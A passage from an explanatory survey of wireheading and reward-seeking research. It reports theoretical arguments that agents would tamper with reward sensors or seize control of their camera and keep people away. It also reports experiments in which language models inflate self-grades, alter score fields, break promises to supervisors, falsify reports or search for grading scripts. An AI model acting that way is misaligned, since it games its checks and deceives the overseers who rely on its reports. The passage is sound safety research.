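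The theorem requires at least one permitted action. Everitt and Hutter also assume that B and C agree wherever the sensor is accurate, so that honest actions satisfy the constraint. To show that the agent learns the true function, they further assume that sensors become distorted only if the agent deliberately distorts them. The constraint does not exclude all tampering. It allows the agent to make the sensor stick at 0 in the neutral position, where every candidate predicts 0 anyway, although the agent gains nothing by doing so.

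In a toy simulation, the agents could move directly to any of 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the reward, one always reported −3, and one always reported 3. The reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent worked out C over ten candidate functions from two states whose sensors its designers knew to be accurate. Under most settings, the constraint left it only actions that led to states with an accurate sensor. This confirms the algebra for a single decision, but Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences of decisions to later work. Petersen shares their doubts about how far the fix generalizes.

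An appendix to the same paper gives a joint distribution of the kind required by footnote 4. The utility function does not depend on the action, the true reward follows from the utility function and the state, and the observed reward follows from the true reward and the state. An agent with these beliefs could pursue the true reward directly. Everitt and Hutter fear that such an agent will be too hard to build in most settings, because the designers would have to specify how every state distorts the reward signal.

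### Learning that the agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, extended the analysis to agents that act and learn over many steps. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history only helps it find out which environment it is in. With μ for an environment and R for a reward function that scores complete histories:

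P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process of this kind satisfies the condition in footnote 4. A process is called unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which brings a reward of 10, or a doctor, which brings 1, and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child gets the same answer from either. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the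 process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 for either career, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals "white wins" and "black wins" without swapping the sides. Each goal still has probability 1/2, but the agent now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve. As in Armstrong's case of the hard and easy options, the probabilities of the goals stay the same while their connection to a fact changes.

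Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, for which the right career is the one the mother would have named if the agent had followed a fixed default route to her. They used her answer to measure both agents' true reward.

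| What the parents say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

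The second row shows the Cake or Death problem again, since the trained agent avoids asking a question because it has learned what the answer leads to. In the first row, the agent walks to the mother even though her answer is never in doubt, because only hearing the answer counts as evidence.

### The easy and the hard problem

Researchers now distinguish an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, the designers already have the right utility function and only need to connect it to the agent properly. Equation (2) solves this problem. In the hard problem, the values are in people's heads, and the agent has to learn them from people it can influence. For example, an agent that has correctly located value in human preferences might still give everyone a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

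*Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing for this by asking whether the machine would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. A value learner would if P2 treats people's final statements as true. Forbidding the machine to influence people would not solve the problem because, as Soares notes, even a question meant to clear up an ambiguity affects the person who answers it. P2 therefore has to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, but equation (3) does not specify how, so the designers must.

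The counterfactual method removes the motive by tying the right values to something the machine can no longer affect, such as what people would have written down if nobody had switched it on. But the designers then have to settle in advance what counts as writing or asking, and who counts as a person. They also lose the safeguard of being able to correct P2 while the machine runs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so keeping that power would give the machine a reason to influence the corrections.

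## Whether trained reinforcement learners pursue reward

Dewey proposed both replacements because he expected a reinforcement learner to pursue its own reward. A machine that runs equation (1) does so by definition. But engineers rarely build a capable learner by writing such a rule into it. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. A training algorithm then changes the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The algorithm uses the reward, but the network does not have to predict or even represent it.

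Training can therefore produce an agent that earns high reward while aiming at something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the agent's training scores would not have revealed the difference.

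Language models are even further from equation (1). In the usual form of training, only the algorithm that adjusts the weights receives the reward, so the model's input has no exact counterpart to Dewey's history h, which includes a reward in every cycle. If such a model pursues reward, it has to infer what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will accept.

### The dispute over "by definition"

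Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats one of Turner's examples, a machine that learns to grab trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. This rule earns reward in training but does not refer to reward. A machine that had learned nothing else would leave its reward button alone, because it would never compare the reward from working with the reward from tampering with the button.

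A commenter on "Stable Pointers to Value", a post by the researcher Abram Demski, disputed Dewey's premise on similar grounds. Demski granted that the definition of a reinforcement learner does not require it to maximize reward. He still thought the danger was real, because training feedback cannot penalize a model that tracks the reward process itself.

Suppose a grader judges 95 tasks out of 100 as its designers would and gets the other five wrong. A model that always gives the answer the designers want earns reward on 95 tasks, while one that gives whatever the grader accepts earns it on all 100. If the designers correct the five mistakes, the two models earn the same reward, but no correction makes the second model earn less than the first. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about a model that predicts the grader correctly.

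This explains why further training might fail to remove an aim of pleasing the grader, but it does not show that training creates one. Turner's trash-grabber also earns full reward as long as its rule suits its tasks, so the feedback cannot penalize that rule either.

### Deriving the seizure of reward from assumptions

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start instead with an agent that plans far ahead and learns how its environment works. They derive from six assumptions that the agent would seize control of its reward.

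In their example, a box displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. What the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises to 1, then reward depends on what the camera reads, and the agent has reason to take control of the camera and keep people away from it.

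*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a later essay by one of the paper's authors, estimates how likely each assumption is to fail. The estimates are deliberately optimistic about human survival and concern very advanced agents whose makers have not tried to avoid the assumptions.

| Assumption | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
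| The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| The agent has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the box | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| Testing the two hypotheses costs the agent little, whichever is true | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
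| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

On these figures, the most doubtful assumptions concern rational learning, bias and what an agent loses by running a test. The argument would fail if a designer could build in a strong bias towards the box. The essay gives only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption.

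Turner's kind of objection also applies to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that the agent plans for reward at all. The essay responds to unnamed critics who raise this objection. It concedes that an agent rewarded only for winning at chess could do superbly by trying to win at chess. But suppose trainers keep putting an agent into unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times. To do well, it has to form ideas about what produces the score, test them, and act on the best one. According to the essay, this is the same as deliberately optimizing reward, and an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere.

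The example works for an agent that sees its score as it plays. It applies less well to a model that never receives its reward as input, although such a model may see substitutes, such as the results of software tests. The essay includes no experiment to test whether the strategy transfers from games to other work.

The critics also pointed out that people mostly do not try to maximize dopamine, which is supposed to act as the brain's reward. The essay's reply is that people are not pure reinforcement learners, since they have innate drives such as sexual attraction, which appears before any experience that could have rewarded it. This is a fair reason to distrust the comparison, but it also limits how far the theory applies to language models, which already have dispositions from training on text when reinforcement learning begins.

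### When a model writes its own grade

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove that an agent can have an incentive to manipulate how its reward is measured. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. One action, always available, manipulates the measurement and gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r < 1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly once and then doing as well as possible is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so manipulating is worth at least 1 − r more.

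The proof concerns the best possible policy. To see what policies training would produce, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the "control" condition, the reward was an external score. In "honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In "selfgrade", the reward was the model's own grade.

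On summarization, Llama's reward under selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average under selfgrade and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating them earned no extra reward. So a large part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining gap of about 0.37. Under selfgrade, inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while getting about 75% of the answers right.

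This supports Dewey's prediction more than his premise. Control over the reward did displace the task, at least for Llama, but this could happen without either model pursuing reward. A habit of writing a high number would be enough, because training strengthens that habit each time it is rewarded. The manipulation was also as easy as it could be, since the models did not have to discover a sensor or get past a guard. Africa and Ting caution that larger models may behave differently.

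In the toy project *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and those ratings became the answers' rewards. The rating reply earned reward only for naming a valid number, so the training did not directly favour high ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models behaved very differently, so control of the reward did not lead them all to one strategy, let alone one goal. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to describe its own answer as a complete draft worthy of top marks.

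Designers who look only at task results can also miss manipulation. Language models in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* learned shortcuts in four test environments, including altering a score field they had access to. In some cases, their ordinary performance held steady or improved as the shortcut became more common.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to testing Dewey's premise. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model whose goal is to help the user will usually act like one whose goal is to please the grader, so the team changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

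They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used double marks much more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's. Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

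The method works only if the two authorities disagree. In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that switched to double quotation marks might have been trying to please its users.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Its preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less. On two of the four main evaluations, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

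Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

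The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The rate changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

The method also identified models already known to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to do so. On one coding-style choice, that version's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model.

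These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only instills habits like trash-grabbing. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior in response to new information about what earns reward, as a machine that runs equation (1) would. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and also shown stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned that it should please the grader, and answered 4.

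But Dewey's argument requires reward to be the final goal, and the definition used here deliberately doesn't specify whether it is. A model might please its grader to keep further training from changing some other goal. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the view that late o3 merely seeks reward within the current task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

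How far ahead a model looks also matters, because a model that wants only a high score on its current task has much less reason than Dewey's machine to gather energy or guard itself. The experiments measured whether models chose the grader's preferred style or broke a promise to satisfy the grader. They did not test whether any model would take control of the grader, although some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it.

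### When reward-seeking spreads

If training may or may not produce reward-seeking, researchers need to know what favours it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward replaces reproductive success.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. These earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.6. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the share after one round is

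0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.129

After eight rounds, the share has risen from 10% to about 53%. It would stay at 10% if both kinds of answer earned the same reward, and if no answers involved such reasoning at first, training would have nothing to strengthen.

A trait can spread in this way without causing any of the reward. The same study trained a simple simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A second trait, which was not part of the reward function, became more common when it tended to occur with quality and less common when it tended to occur without it. So a rise in reasoning about graders does not by itself show that the reasoning helps a model earn reward.

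Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A learner practises a trick for one kind of programming puzzle only on those puzzles, while working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. Dewey expected trouble to grow with intelligence, but on this account it also depends on the variety of the training, which developers can measure and change.

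### Designing rewards with more care

Dewey returned to reinforcement learning in 2014 with the "reward engineering principle". According to this principle, designing rewards becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous. The worry is the same as in 2011, but Dewey now presents it as a problem for people who keep using rewards to work on.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, credits the term to Dewey and uses it in *Reward engineering* for research that replaces a goal that is hard to optimize with a more convenient substitute produced by machine learning. For example, if human judgement is too expensive to collect for every action, one system can learn to predict the judgements, and its predictions can serve as another system's reward. Christiano also suggests training a system to generate difficult test cases, with extra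 reward for those the current model gets wrong. He expected such work to stay useful as AI techniques changed, and thought that a clever trick might make some of these problems much easier.

A capable learner could still exploit a predicted judgement, so the judgement behind it has to be good. Christiano later argued that direct human supervision works only if the evaluator knows more than the machine about what is good, and greater intelligence does not guarantee this. For example, someone judging whether a picture is original may have to compare it with every existing picture, while a machine that copied one needed to look at only that one. The evaluator would therefore also need to see how the machine made the picture.
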